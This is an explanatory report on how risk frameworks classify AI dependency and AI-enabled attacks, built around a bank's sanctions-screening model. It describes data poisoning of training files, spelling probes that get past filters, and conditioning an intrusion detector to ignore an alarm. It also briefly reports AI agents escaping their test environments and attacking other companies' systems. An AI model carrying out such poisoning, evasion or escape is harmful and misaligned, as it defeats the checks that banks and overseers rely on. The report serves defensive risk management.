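# AI as an operational dependency and AI as an attack vector in cyber and operational risk frameworks

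## An AI-dependent service and the ways it can fail

Artificial intelligence adds to an organisation's risks in two ways. It may be an operational dependency, where a service needs an AI model to run and stops or goes wrong when the model does. It may also be an attack vector, the route or means by which an attacker does harm, either by using AI to break into a system or by attacking an AI system directly. Banks, regulators and standards bodies classify these risks in frameworks, which determine who in a firm manages a risk and which rules apply to it. Some frameworks treat dependency and attack separately, while others combine them.

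Finance has the most developed rules, and two of its terms come up often. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from external events. It includes both a clerk's typing error and a burglary. Operational resilience is the ability to keep delivering a service, or to restore it in time, when something fails. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) explains that British resilience rules require a firm to identify its important services, set in advance the maximum disruption it can accept to each, and stay within that limit under severe but plausible conditions.

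### A bank that screens payments

A bank might use an outside AI model to help check payments against sanctions lists. The law forbids banks to move money for people and companies under government sanctions, and *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a study of name matching on sanctions data, puts fines for compliance failures in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Screening software compares the names and addresses in each payment with the lists. Because spellings vary, it uses fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two strings of text are. Fuzzy matching raises many false alarms, and each one holds up a payment until an analyst clears it.

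Allen and Hatfield (2025) of the US Federal Reserve Board tested large language models against fuzzy matching in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*. They gave each model 2,756 pairs of names or addresses to compare. On average, the larger models cut false alarms by 92% and raised detection by 11% compared with the best fuzzy method, but they ran more than 10,000 times slower. Allen and Hatfield therefore proposed a cascade, in which exact and fuzzy matching settle the easy cases and only the uncertain ones go to a language model. This cut the running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy. They tested prepared pairs rather than a full screening system, so a working bank might see smaller gains.

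The bank in the example uses such a cascade. It sends uncertain pairs to an outside provider's model over an API, the connection through which one company's software calls another's. The payment waits for an analyst if the model returns "same party" and goes out if it returns "different party". The provider has tuned the model on past decisions by the bank's analysts.

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) gives some idea of how much a bank can depend on a model. Huyut screened 12,200 synthetic customers with fuzzy matching and had three freely downloadable models clear the alerts under a written bank policy. The models passed between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000 on to a second-level investigator, compared with 135.5 when there was no clearing step. A bank that loses its model and sends every alert to investigators would therefore give them at least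 eight times as many innocent customers to check. Keeping a simple rule that compares dates of birth would limit the increase, since that rule passed on 24.4 per 1,000. The models also made mistakes in normal operation. After Huyut removed 21 wrongly built test cases, the models still missed 1.6% to 2.2% of the listed people who had raised an alert, while the date rule missed none. Huyut tested customers, not payments, so the ratios are only a guide.

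### Six ways it can fail

The simplest failure is a provider outage. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok went down within the same few hours. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Nobody has publicly confirmed a common cause. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but three at once are unusual. The overlap matters to a bank that relies on a second provider as its backup, because both could fail together. SpaceXAI apologised to the "compute partners" affected by the Memphis outage, so other companies' services evidently ran on the same site.

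A bank can also lose access to a provider whose systems are working normally. On 12 June 2026 the US government put export controls on two new Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and general access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days later, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Smaller disputes can have the same effect. Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at the fintech company Belo for over 15 hours, which Belo's technology chief called a false positive in Financial Express' *Claude ‘takes down’ fintech startup as Anthropic suspends over 60 accounts*. Semafor's *JPMorgan restricts Anthropic in Hong Kong* reports that JPMorgan Chase itself ended its Hong Kong staff's access under pressure from Washington and Anthropic. In *Building Resilience In The Age Of Export-Controlled AI*, the Indian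 lawyers Viswanathan and Wadehra add insolvency and contract disputes to the possible causes, and doubt that banks could bring the work in-house.

Silent degradation is harder to notice because the model keeps answering on time and in the expected format while its answers get worse. Shelby names two ordinary causes: the cases reaching the model drift away from those it handles well, or the provider changes the underlying model. Monitoring that only checks whether the model responds will report the service as healthy throughout.

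Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that worsened Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One bug, which sent requests to wrongly configured servers, began on 5 August by affecting 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 and reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The company's own evaluations did not detect the decline, and for weeks its staff could not distinguish users' reports of it from the usual complaints. A bank's exposure would have depended on how it accessed the model, because the same bug peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's cloud service. This is the provider's own account and does not measure harm to any customer's service, but it shows that a model's maker can take weeks to find such a fault.

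A flood of costly requests harms the service through its volume. Allen and Hatfield had to add buffering to stay within their cloud provider's quotas, and they expect cost, delay and API limits to restrict the use of language models in fast payments. Anyone who can send the bank thousands of small payments with names that nearly match a sanctions list can therefore fill the queue and run up the bill. A programming mistake that makes the bank's software repeat each request, or a new sanctions list full of common surnames, can have the same effect.

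In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data the model learns from or consults. In the example, that could be the file of analysts' past decisions or the bank's copy of the sanctions list. The attacker wants particular payments to pass, preferably without changing anything else.

The last failure is an intrusion carried out with AI, which need not touch the screening model. An attacker uses an AI system to get into the bank's network, then halts the screening service, alters it or copies its data. Shelby reports that in May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury warned that the most capable models already exceed what a skilled human can do in this kind of work, at greater speed and lower cost.

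### Two lines that people confuse

In these failures, AI can be a system the bank relies on, the target of an attack, or the attacker's tool. One event can involve more than one of these roles.

| Failure | Is there an attacker? | AI's role |
|---|---|---|
| Provider outage | Usually not | Relied on |
| Withdrawn access | No | Relied on |
| Silent degradation | Sometimes | Relied on; also attacked if someone caused it |
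| Flood of requests | Sometimes | Relied on; also attacked if deliberate |
| Poisoned data | Yes | Relied on and attacked |
| Intrusion with AI | Usually | Attacker's tool; sometimes also relied on or attacked |

The middle column separates malicious events from the rest, a division that can be called the intent line. The right-hand column divides events by what the AI was doing in them, which is the role line. The two lines divide events differently, although people often talk as if dependency belonged with accidents and AI security with attacks. A poisoned model, for example, is the target of an attack, but it is harmful because the bank depends on it. If the bank had used the model only to draft newsletters, the same poisoning would not have let any payment through.

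Published taxonomies tend to divide AI risks along a single line. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), written for people who audit AI systems, divides them by intent. It puts data poisoning under security and unintentional failures under reliability because it treats threat modelling and quality assurance as different disciplines. The same wrong answer from the same model can therefore fall into either category, depending on whether someone caused it deliberately. *SoK* (2026), a survey of frontier AI and critical infrastructure, describes the common division into attacks using AI and attacks on AI. It accepts both as relevant but finds the division insufficient, because the division leaves out how AI changes the way risks build up and interact. An ordinary outage also fits neither category, since both assume an attacker.

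A case from the summer of 2026 fits neatly into neither category. *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reported that Anthropic's AI agents had broken out of their test environments three times and attacked other companies' systems. AI carried out the intrusions, but the agents belonged to a developer running tests, not a criminal gang. Whether the intrusions count as malicious depends on whether malice requires a human who meant harm.

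### Fault, error and failure

Engineers settled on a vocabulary for such problems well before language models. The standard statement, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), defines a failure as the event in which a service departs from correct service. An error is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". Faults can lie dormant for a long time until some input activates them, and many errors never reach the user. A failure in one system can also be a fault for another. When the provider's model fails, for example, that failure is an external fault for the bank's screening service. The paper defines dependence as the extent to which one system's dependability affects another's, so the bank's dependence on its provider is a matter of degree.

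They divide human-made faults into malicious ones, which someone introduces to do harm, and non-malicious ones. A malicious fault from outside the system is an attack. They call this division "objective" and use "intent" for whether the person acted deliberately. The line drawn above by intent is their line between malicious and non-malicious faults. Separating the two terms is useful because many harmful acts are deliberate without being malicious. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding tool to reduce delays, and users found the tool less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* calls this the wrong trade-off, and the company reversed it on 7 April. The change did not affect the API, so it would not have affected the bank in the example.

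The 2004 text is unclear on whether the agents that broke out count as malicious. It describes malice in terms of the objectives of developers and other humans, but its list of intruders includes "malicious entities (humans and other systems)".

Security specialists sort harm by three properties, which Avižienis and colleagues also define. Confidentiality is the absence of unauthorised disclosure, integrity is the absence of improper alterations to a system, and availability is readiness for correct service. An outage is a loss of availability for the bank, and a thief who copies its payment records breaches confidentiality. Integrity is harder to apply because "improper" has two senses. In security it means "unauthorised", which covers the poisoner's changes but not a bad update from the provider's own engineers. The broader engineering sense can cover both.

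Two different faults can cause the same failure. For example, a sanctions list names ABC International Ltd., a fictitious company that Allen and Hatfield use as an illustration, and a payment arrives for "ABC Int'l Limited". A correct service would hold the payment.

In the malicious version, someone with access to the file of past decisions adds entries that mark abbreviated names as different companies. The provider tunes the model on this file, and the fault lies dormant while the model screens unabbreviated names as before. The abbreviated name in the payment then activates the fault. The resulting error is the model's internal assessment, "different party". The screening service fails when this answer reaches the bank and the bank releases the payment.

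In the accidental version, nobody tampers with anything. The provider updates the model behind the same API, and the updated model happens to treat abbreviated names as different companies. This is plausible, since one of the models Huyut tested dismissed names with typing errors or a changed word order as different names. As before, an abbreviated name then leads to a wrong assessment and a released payment.

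In both versions, the bank's records would show a timely, well-formed answer. Avižienis and colleagues would call this an unsignalled content failure, because the content was wrong and no warning went out. However, the poisoner knows which spelling will pass and can keep using it, while the accident favours nobody in particular. Until someone investigates which of the two happened, the event has no settled place on the intent line.

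People who design and apply risk frameworks can respond in three ways. They can separate attacks from ordinary failures, because an adversary, unlike a bug, chooses targets and adapts to defences. They can protect the service whatever the cause, because customers need correct and timely payments whether a bug, a government order or an intruder causes the failure. Or they can treat dependence and attack as one risk, because the more a bank relies on a model, the more an attacker gains by accessing it.

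## The case for separating attacks from ordinary failures

A bank can estimate ordinary failures from experience. If its screening model wrongly clears 2% of listed names, close to the rate Huyut measured, and 100 payments to listed companies reach it in a year, the bank can expect to release about two. The estimate works because nobody chose the spellings with the model in mind. But a sanctioned company can try different spellings of its name until a payment goes through, then use that spelling for the rest. Each held payment delays the company and may alert an analyst, so the search can fail. If it succeeds, nearly all the later payments go out.

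A system's ordinary failure rate is an average over the inputs that happen to arrive, so it is a poor guide to an attacker's success, which depends on the worst input the attacker can find. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* illustrates the gap with published benchmark results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The testers put a person's email address into the text the model was working from, then tried to make the model reveal it. The model never did so without an example to follow, but it revealed the address in 51% of trials after one example of an address being given away, and in 84% after three. A firm that had watched only the plain requests would have recorded no leaks. For this reason, Eticas, an auditing company, grades a system on its worst result. The model is long out of date, so the percentages don't show how current models would perform.

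Attackers can also distort the record from which defenders learn. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, give the example of an intrusion detector that keeps learning from a network's daily activity. An attacker works out how to set off its alarm and does so repeatedly without causing damage. The detector learns to treat the pattern as a false alarm and stops warning its operators, so the attacker can then use the same pattern in a real attack. Megas and colleagues also expect many AI-enabled attacks to go undetected until defenders understand them better, so counts of past attacks are probably too low.

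If a bank's main and backup providers are each down 1% of the time and their outages are unrelated, both will be down together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. That calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who wants to stop the bank's payments, because the attacker has good reason to hit both at once.

History is an imperfect guide to accidents too. Failures at different providers may be related, as the overlapping outages of September 2026 suggest. Megas and colleagues warn that it can be impossible to predict how a change to a model will affect it without making the change and testing the result. But the case for separation requires only that accidents do not respond to defences. Buying a backup from another provider does not make a routing error at a bank's main provider more likely, but an attacker who finds the main service well protected may turn to the backup.

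### What each kind of failure calls for

Eticas keeps attacks and accidents apart "because threat modeling and quality assurance are different disciplines". In threat modelling, an analyst starts by listing who might want to harm the service, what they want, what access they have and which route would be easiest. In quality assurance, a tester checks how often the service departs from its specification on expected inputs.

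As a general rule, Eticas's auditors split a risk category if assessing it would take two different methods, and merge two risks if they would always test them together. By this rule, a poisoned screening model and an accidentally degraded one belong in separate categories, even though both release the same payment. Rerunning the model on a fixed set of known cases may well expose a bad update, but it will expose poisoning only if the set includes the spelling the attacker chose, and a careful attacker will choose one that it lacks. To find the poisoning, the bank also has to check who could write to the file of past decisions. The vocabulary differs too, because a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) sorts them partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, none of which an outage has.

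The two kinds of failure also call for different responses. After a bad update, the bank can restore the previous version of the model, and the sooner it does so the better. After an intrusion, restoring the previous version may destroy evidence of how the attacker got in and leave the same route open. Investigators therefore want to preserve evidence before repairs begin, which can keep the service down for longer.

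AI makes this evidence harder to collect. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May 2026 event where more than 400 people discussed the problem. (SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.) ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that an AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. They need records made at the time. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants saw a conflict between keeping prompts, outputs and logs of the AI's tool use, and protecting the sensitive information in them. In the bank example, those records would contain customers' names and payments.

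An attacker may also still be active. Workshop participants pointed out that cutting off one computer may not stop a compromised AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself using other software). The agent may hold permissions on several connected services, and the defenders have to revoke those too. A provider outage also creates a lot of work for the bank, but there is no opponent to shut out.

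The main tools for preventing accidents are testing and change control, which means recording and checking every alteration before it reaches users. Megas and colleagues recommend recording any change to an AI system's hardware, software, settings or training data. If the system's answers get worse, engineers can then look up what changed at that time and find the cause.

Publishing the details of an accident lets others learn from it at little risk. After its bugs of 2025, Anthropic published when each had begun and which models it had affected. Customers could compare those dates with their own records, and nobody could exploit the bugs because the company had already fixed them. But if a bank publishes a spelling that slips past its sanctions filter before closing the gap, any sanctioned company can use it. The bank may also not want intruders to know they have been detected, and anti-money-laundering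 law in Britain and the United States restricts what it may tell a customer it has reported as suspicious. Some of this secrecy is temporary, since security teams commonly publish the details of a weakness once a fix is available.

The tools for handling attacks and ordinary failures overlap. Engineers investigating an accident also need good logs, and Megas and colleagues note that even a minor change can open a weakness for AI-enabled attacks, so change control is also a security measure. This overlap weakens the case for separate tools more than the case for separate instructions, because an engineer told to restore the service at once and an investigator told to touch nothing cannot both follow their instructions.

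### Lines drawn by intent

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets global standards for bank regulation, has long separated hacking from breakdowns. It sorts operational losses into seven event types. Damage from hacking and theft of information come under external fraud, in a subcategory called systems security. Failures of hardware, software, telecommunications and utilities come under business disruption and system failures. A bank therefore records a loss to an intruder and a loss from a provider's outage as different types. The Committee has also reported on malicious and non-malicious incidents separately.

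The Basel types only partly follow intent. They also separate insiders from outsiders, so an employee who poisoned the screening model for gain would probably cause an internal fraud loss. Damage to physical assets covers both terrorism and natural disasters. Silent degradation fits best under execution, delivery and process management, for which the Committee's examples include misoperation of a model or system, data-entry errors and vendor disputes. The type of an accidental AI failure can therefore depend on whether the model stopped or gave wrong answers. The Committee wrote these types for Basel II, the 2004 banking rules, long before banks used language models.

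The US Department of Homeland Security used both intent and role in its 2024 guidelines for critical infrastructure, meaning services such as power, water and banking. The guidelines have three categories:

- attacks using AI, in which someone uses AI to plan, improve or scale up a physical or cyber attack;
- attacks targeting AI systems that support critical infrastructure;
- failures in AI design and implementation, which are shortcomings in how people plan, build, run or maintain an AI system that lead to malfunctions or other unintended effects.

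The guidelines separate failures from attacks by intent, and separate the two kinds of attack by the role of AI. This comes close to what supporters of separation want, because an operator can see whether a category involves an adversary. The categories cover dependence on AI less well. When Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026 because of US export controls, neither model had malfunctioned. A bank that lost access could call this a failure of design and implementation only by blaming its own lack of a fallback. The guidelines are voluntary, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind them in January 2025.

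The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,700 risks collected from 74 existing frameworks, treats intent as one label among several. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* explains that the repository records whether a human or an AI causes each risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. A separate set of labels covers the subject, such as privacy or discrimination.

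The compilers call harm "intentional" when it is an expected result of pursuing a goal, which is broader than "malicious". A developer that knowingly accepts worse answers to make its tool faster could qualify. Cause and intent are separate fields, so a user of the repository could label the escape of the Anthropic agents from their test environments as intentional and caused by an AI, without having to find a human wrongdoer. But many descriptions of risk leave intent unclear. In the first version, from 2024, the compilers labelled roughly 35% of risks intentional and 37% unintentional, and could not place the rest in either group.

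### Lines drawn by role

The Cyber AI Profile, a draft by Megas and colleagues, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It has three focus areas. Secure covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, including their data and suppliers. Defend covers using AI in cyber defence, for example to sort alerts. Thwart covers resisting attackers who use AI. NIST draws the areas as overlapping circles, and co-author Barbara Cuthill expects that every organisation will have to deal with all three.

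The profile is unfinished. NIST published the preliminary draft by Megas and colleagues on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It planned a fuller public draft for later in 2026, but in March its catalogue still listed only the December text. According to the draft, significant changes are possible.

New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, made a similar distinction in October 2024. Its guidance explains how firms should apply the state's existing cybersecurity rules to AI and adds no new requirements. Two of the four main risks it describes come from attackers' use of AI, which makes impersonation more convincing and cyberattacks faster or larger. The other two come from firms' own use of AI, which gathers large amounts of private data that thieves may want and increases reliance on outside suppliers. The guidance treats that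 reliance mainly as a security problem, because an attacker who compromises a supplier may then reach the firm.

Classifying incidents by whether AI is the target or the cause does not always separate attacks from accidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), from the May workshop, proposes two categories of AI incident. In "AI under attack", an adversary compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. In "misuse or malfunction", the use or failure of AI causes harm. The second category includes both a government that uses AI accounts to run hacking operations and a model that invents facts. A bank that used this scheme would put an AI-driven intrusion in the same category as a hallucination, although only the intrusion involves an adversary who will adapt. The grouping may suit an AI developer better, since in both cases the developer has to work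 out what its model did and how to prevent a repeat.

These schemes differ most in where they would put an AI outage that nobody caused deliberately.

| Framework | Main line | Place of an AI outage with no attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Basel event types | Intent, with exceptions | Business disruption and system failures |
| Homeland Security guidelines | Intent, then role for attacks | Design and implementation failures, if a defect caused it |
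| MIT AI Risk Repository | Intent, as one of several labels | Unintentional |
| *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* | Intent | Reliability |
| Megas and colleagues | Role | No focus area of its own |
| New York guidance | Role | None of the four main risks |
| Raunak and Cihon | Role | Misuse or malfunction, if it causes harm |

### Separate channels of systemic risk

Authorities that monitor the whole financial system also treat dependence and attack as separate risks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, lists the main ways AI could threaten the system in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). One is dependence on outside providers in a concentrated market, where a disruption at a key provider could affect many institutions. Cyber risk is a separate entry, and so are market correlations, which arise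 when many firms trade or lend based on the output of similar models. The last entry combines model risk, data quality and governance.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system as a whole, made a comparable list in April 2025. It named the use of AI in the core decisions of banks and insurers, its use in financial markets, operational risks from reliance on AI service providers, and a changing external cyber threat. This list, too, separates a provider's failure from an attacker's new abilities.

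The main reason to list AI dependency and AI-enabled attacks separately is that exposure to one can change without the other. A bank that uses no AI has no AI provider to lose, but criminals can still use AI to attack it. If it then moves its payment screening to a single outside model, it becomes exposed to that provider's outages even if no criminal targets it. The remedies also differ. Spreading work across several providers reduces the harm from one provider's outage, but it does little against a convincing fake call to the bank's staff.

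Attacks on AI systems are the exception, because they become more damaging as firms rely more on those systems. The FSB acknowledges this in its entry on cyber risk, where it includes firms' heavy use of data and growing use of specialised providers among the factors that give attackers more openings. The FSB lists the channels separately but does not claim that they never overlap.

### When nobody attacked

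The main objection to separation is that security frameworks exist to deal with attackers, so they offer little help to the person on duty when a model stops responding and no attacker is involved. The Cyber AI Profile is a good place to check this claim, because Megas and colleagues wrote it for any organisation that uses AI, whether it builds the technology or buys it.

The draft profile's stated scope supports the objection, because it excludes anything beyond cybersecurity and all three focus areas concern security. Yet the detailed entries on governance and on identifying risks contain more about ordinary failure than the scope suggests, including measures that would help in an outage no attacker caused. The draft recommends that organisations identify the business outcomes that rely on AI and tell the relevant teams about them, and for the Secure area it gives this the highest of its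 three priority levels. The same entry describes AI output as unpredictable and calls for backup plans. For AI used in cyber defence, the draft recommends human checks against drift and hallucination as well as manipulation. It also recommends an inventory of computing hardware, partly to make sure there is enough capacity.

However, the governance entries offer little help, because they call for backup plans without explaining how long a service may be down, what should replace the model or how to test the replacement. On suppliers, Megas and colleagues observe that AI services make an organisation more reliant on others for data, computing power and models. They conclude that this makes it more important to know one's suppliers, but that the methods for identifying and ranking them stay the same. In such cases, they write that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". This may be sound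 advice for finding out which supplier matters most, but it gives a bank no way to judge whether another model could take over its screening at short notice.

The draft also describes some ordinary failures as if they were attacks. One entry lists concept drift, a change over time in the relationship between a model's inputs and the right answers, among "new attack vectors". For instance, sanctioned companies might start using a new form of address. An attacker could cause drift on purpose, but it can also happen without one. Another entry classes a model's unexpected output on unfamiliar inputs as a threat to the organisation. These may be slips in an early draft, but if a bank copied them into its own risk register, its security team could end up looking for an intruder when the model only needed retraining.

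The objection is partly right about the NIST profile, which lists dependence on AI as something organisations should plan for but mostly leaves the planning to others. A supporter of separation can reply that this is a sensible division of labour. On this view, a security framework that tried to cover every outage would dilute the advice that only it can give, and other documents can deal with capacity, contracts and fallbacks. NIST's general cybersecurity framework, on which the profile builds, already includes keeping enough capacity to maintain availability, whether or not there is an attack.

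This reply works only if someone develops the other half, guidance on ordinary failures, which is so far less complete. Eticas has a group for operational resilience within reliability, covering recovery and the ability to keep working after a disruption, but marks it as emerging and has not yet turned it into tests. Its auditors have run their full method on examples from privacy and bias, but not reliability. NIST's plans show a similar imbalance. MeriTalk reports that the agency intends to update its main guide to incident response and is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI, with a "possible" Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. A separate document would cover highly capable agents that go beyond their assigned tasks during training and testing, as Anthropic's did. NIST has set no deadline for any of these. In the meantime, a bank that separates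 attacks from accidents has to look elsewhere for rules on ordinary AI outages. The most developed ones in finance are the rules on operational resilience.

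## The case for protecting the service whatever the cause

A customer whose rent payment fails to arrive has the same problem whether an intruder stopped it or an engineer at the bank's AI provider made a mistake. Advocates of protecting the service therefore want the bank to decide how much disruption its customers can bear and to prepare to stay within that limit whatever the cause.

They also point out that the bank often doesn't know the cause during an incident. Even Anthropic took weeks to find its own bugs in 2025. The Bank of England built this uncertainty into its 2024 cyber stress test. *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (Mackinnon and Benjamin, 2025), a letter to firms from two of its directors, describes how participants modelled corrupted data in the settlement of transactions, the stage at which money and securities change hands. They worked through a suspected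 attack, a confirmed attack and a longer one. In the suspected version, a bank has to choose a response before it knows whether it is under attack.

A bank can start a plan built around the service before it knows the cause of the failure. The manager on duty needs to know that payments have stopped, how long the bank can tolerate that, and what to use in place of the model. One fallback can also serve for many causes, because a provider outage, a suspended account and a flood of requests all leave the bank without a usable model. It also covers causes that nobody listed. Few banks are likely to have planned for US export controls on Anthropic's models, but a bank that could already screen payments without those models did not need a separate plan for the controls.

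### Definitions that include accidents

The Financial Stability Board's *Cyber Lexicon* (2023), a glossary for financial authorities and firms, defines a cyber incident as an event that harms the cyber security of an information system or the information in it, "whether resulting from malicious activity or not". During the 2023 revision, some people wanted to confine the term to malicious activity, but the board kept the broad meaning because most financial authorities already used it in their rules and guidance. Its decision therefore doesn't show that accidents and attacks need the same treatment.

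The term's scope depends on the meaning of cyber security, which the lexicon defines as preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems. A provider's outage counts because it removes availability. A bad model update can also count, because the lexicon defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, regardless of who made the change. This definition is close to the broader engineering sense of integrity, which Avižienis and colleagues distinguished from the security sense.

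The lexicon defines a cyber attack separately, as a malicious attempt to exploit weaknesses in order to damage, disrupt or gain unauthorised access to something of value. Some attempts fail, so not every attack is an incident, and incidents can happen without an attack. The 2023 revision also removed events that only jeopardised security from the definition of an incident, so an event now counts as one only if it has done some harm.

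The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, treats a cyber-attack as a malicious type of "ICT-related incident" (ICT is information and communication technology). Such an incident is an event, or a series of linked events, that the firm did not plan, that compromises the security of its systems, and that harms its data or services. The law's reporting deadlines for major incidents apply whether or not there was an attacker. DORA would not count a failed intrusion that harmed nothing as an attack, although the lexicon would.

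DORA's wording also fits a model that keeps running but performs badly. It treats a function as critical or important if that function's "discontinued, defective or failed performance" would seriously impair a firm's compliance with financial services law. Sanctions screening could well be such a function, and a screening model that releases the wrong payments performs defectively even if it never stops.

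### The British method

British regulators have turned the idea into a procedure. The Financial Conduct Authority protects consumers and oversees markets, while the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* assumes that disruptions will sometimes stop firms providing their services. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to show that they could keep disruptions within limits they had set themselves.

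A bank begins by identifying its important business services. It provides these to people or firms outside the bank, and disrupting them could threaten the bank's soundness or, for some firms, the stability of the UK financial system. The Financial Conduct Authority adds services whose disruption could cause clients intolerable harm. Making payments would qualify. Sanctions screening is an internal step, so it would not qualify alone, but the bank cannot complete a payment without it. In a similar example from the Prudential Regulation Authority, a trade needs clearance from the risk department, so the resources behind that clearance have to be resilient too.

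The bank then maps the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that each service needs. For payments, the map would include the screening model, its provider, the analysts who clear alerts and the bank's copy of the sanctions list. The bank should also understand how far its suppliers rely on their own suppliers, such as the cloud company that hosts the model. If a supplier's failure takes the bank past its limit, the bank is still responsible.

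That limit is the impact tolerance, the maximum tolerable level of disruption to a service, measured by a length of time and any other relevant metrics. The bank sets it at the point where further disruption would put the bank's soundness, or the financial system, at risk. The bank can find this point by imagining the service unavailable for a day, judging the harm, and then trying longer periods until the harm becomes intolerable. The tolerance must hold at peak times and applies to each disruption separately. When setting it, the bank should ignore the cause and probability of a disruption.

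Next, the bank tests whether it can stay within its tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. The tests assume that the disruption has already happened, so they concentrate on response and recovery. A bank can make a scenario harsher by removing more resources or removing them for longer. It should also test some scenarios in which it expects to breach its tolerances, so that its board can decide whether those failures are acceptable and explain the decision to supervisors. The bank has to act on any weakness that a test exposes.

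Staying within tolerance does not always mean keeping the service running. The Prudential Regulation Authority accepts that when a firm cannot be sure of its data, continuing the service can do more harm than stopping it. A bank that found that its model was releasing payments to sanctioned companies might reasonably stop payments until it had another way to screen them.

A bank does consider causes when it chooses its scenarios, but it considers attacks and accidents together. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Operational resilience* (2026), a review of firms' self-assessments, recommends that firms consider events like the 2025 outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare, and that year's cyber-attacks on the carmaker Jaguar and the retailers M&S and the Co-op. A year after the deadline, the method had improved firms' preparations, but the review recognises that many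 firms would still find it a "complex challenge" to stay within tolerance after a severe attack or a significant outage at a supplier.

### When the service runs but the answers are wrong

Time is the only measure that every impact tolerance must include, but it works poorly for a model that keeps running while making more errors. Suppose a bank's model screens 1,000,000 payments a day and wrongly stops 0.2% of them, or 2,000. If an update from the provider raises that rate to 2%, the bank wrongly stops 20,000 payments a day, even though the model still answers every request on time.

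An outage of about 26 minutes would delay as many payments. If payments arrive evenly through the day, the bank receives about 694 a minute, or about 18,000 in 26 minutes.

| Day | Uptime | Payments delayed or wrongly stopped | Outage time that counts towards the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 2,000 | None |
| 26-minute outage | 98.2% | About 20,000 | 26 minutes |
| Degraded model | 100% | 20,000 | None |

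If the bank's tolerance is four hours without the service, the 26-minute outage is well within it. The degradation doesn't count towards the tolerance at all, because the service never stopped, but it continues every day until someone finds it. After ten days the bank has wrongly stopped 180,000 extra payments. An outage that delayed as many payments would have lasted about 4 hours and 20 minutes and breached the tolerance.

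The comparison probably understates the harm from degradation, because software can clear the queue after an outage, but a person has to review each wrongly stopped payment. If each review takes an analyst five minutes, the extra 18,000 a day require 1,500 hours of work, or 200 people working seven and a half hours each.

The British rules address this gap. The Prudential Regulation Authority requires firms to consider adding measures such as the volume or value of interrupted transactions. It also treats a service that continues with "insufficient integrity" as outside its tolerance, but a bank can apply that rule only if it has decided how many errors are too many. A poorly chosen volume measure can also miss the problem. One of the regulator's examples is a minimum percentage of normal capacity. If the bank set that minimum at 95%, it would still record no breach, because 98% of payments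 go through without being wrongly stopped.

A limit on errors would work better. For example, the bank might treat the service as failed if the model wrongly stops more than 0.5% of payments in an hour. About 41,700 payments arrive in an hour, so the usual 83 false declines would become 833. The bank could suspect a problem before analysts had checked any of them, because their queue would be growing so fast.

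Errors in the other direction are harder to catch. If the update made the model release payments to sanctioned companies, the analysts' queue would shrink and no customer would complain. To find such errors, the bank would have to keep sending the model test payments with known correct answers.

### Shelby's AI Resilience Framework

Shelby proposed the AI Resilience Framework in July 2026 to close this gap and several others. Most rules and standards for AI are about whether a system is accurate, fair, well documented and properly supervised. A model can meet all of them and still leave a bank unable to make payments on the day it loses access. Shelby would not write a separate set of AI rules for this problem. The framework extends the procedure that British firms already follow, in five steps:

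1. Map every AI component to the important services that rely on it, including AI inside purchased software and AI that a project team has added without telling anyone.
2. Classify each component by how critical it is and how easily the firm could do without it.
3. Extend the impact tolerance from availability to correctness, and decide in advance how bad the answers must get before the model counts as failed.
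4. Give each component above the lowest tier a fallback, and exercise it.
5. Add up the firm's reliance on each provider, because several minor uses of one provider can amount to a major dependency.

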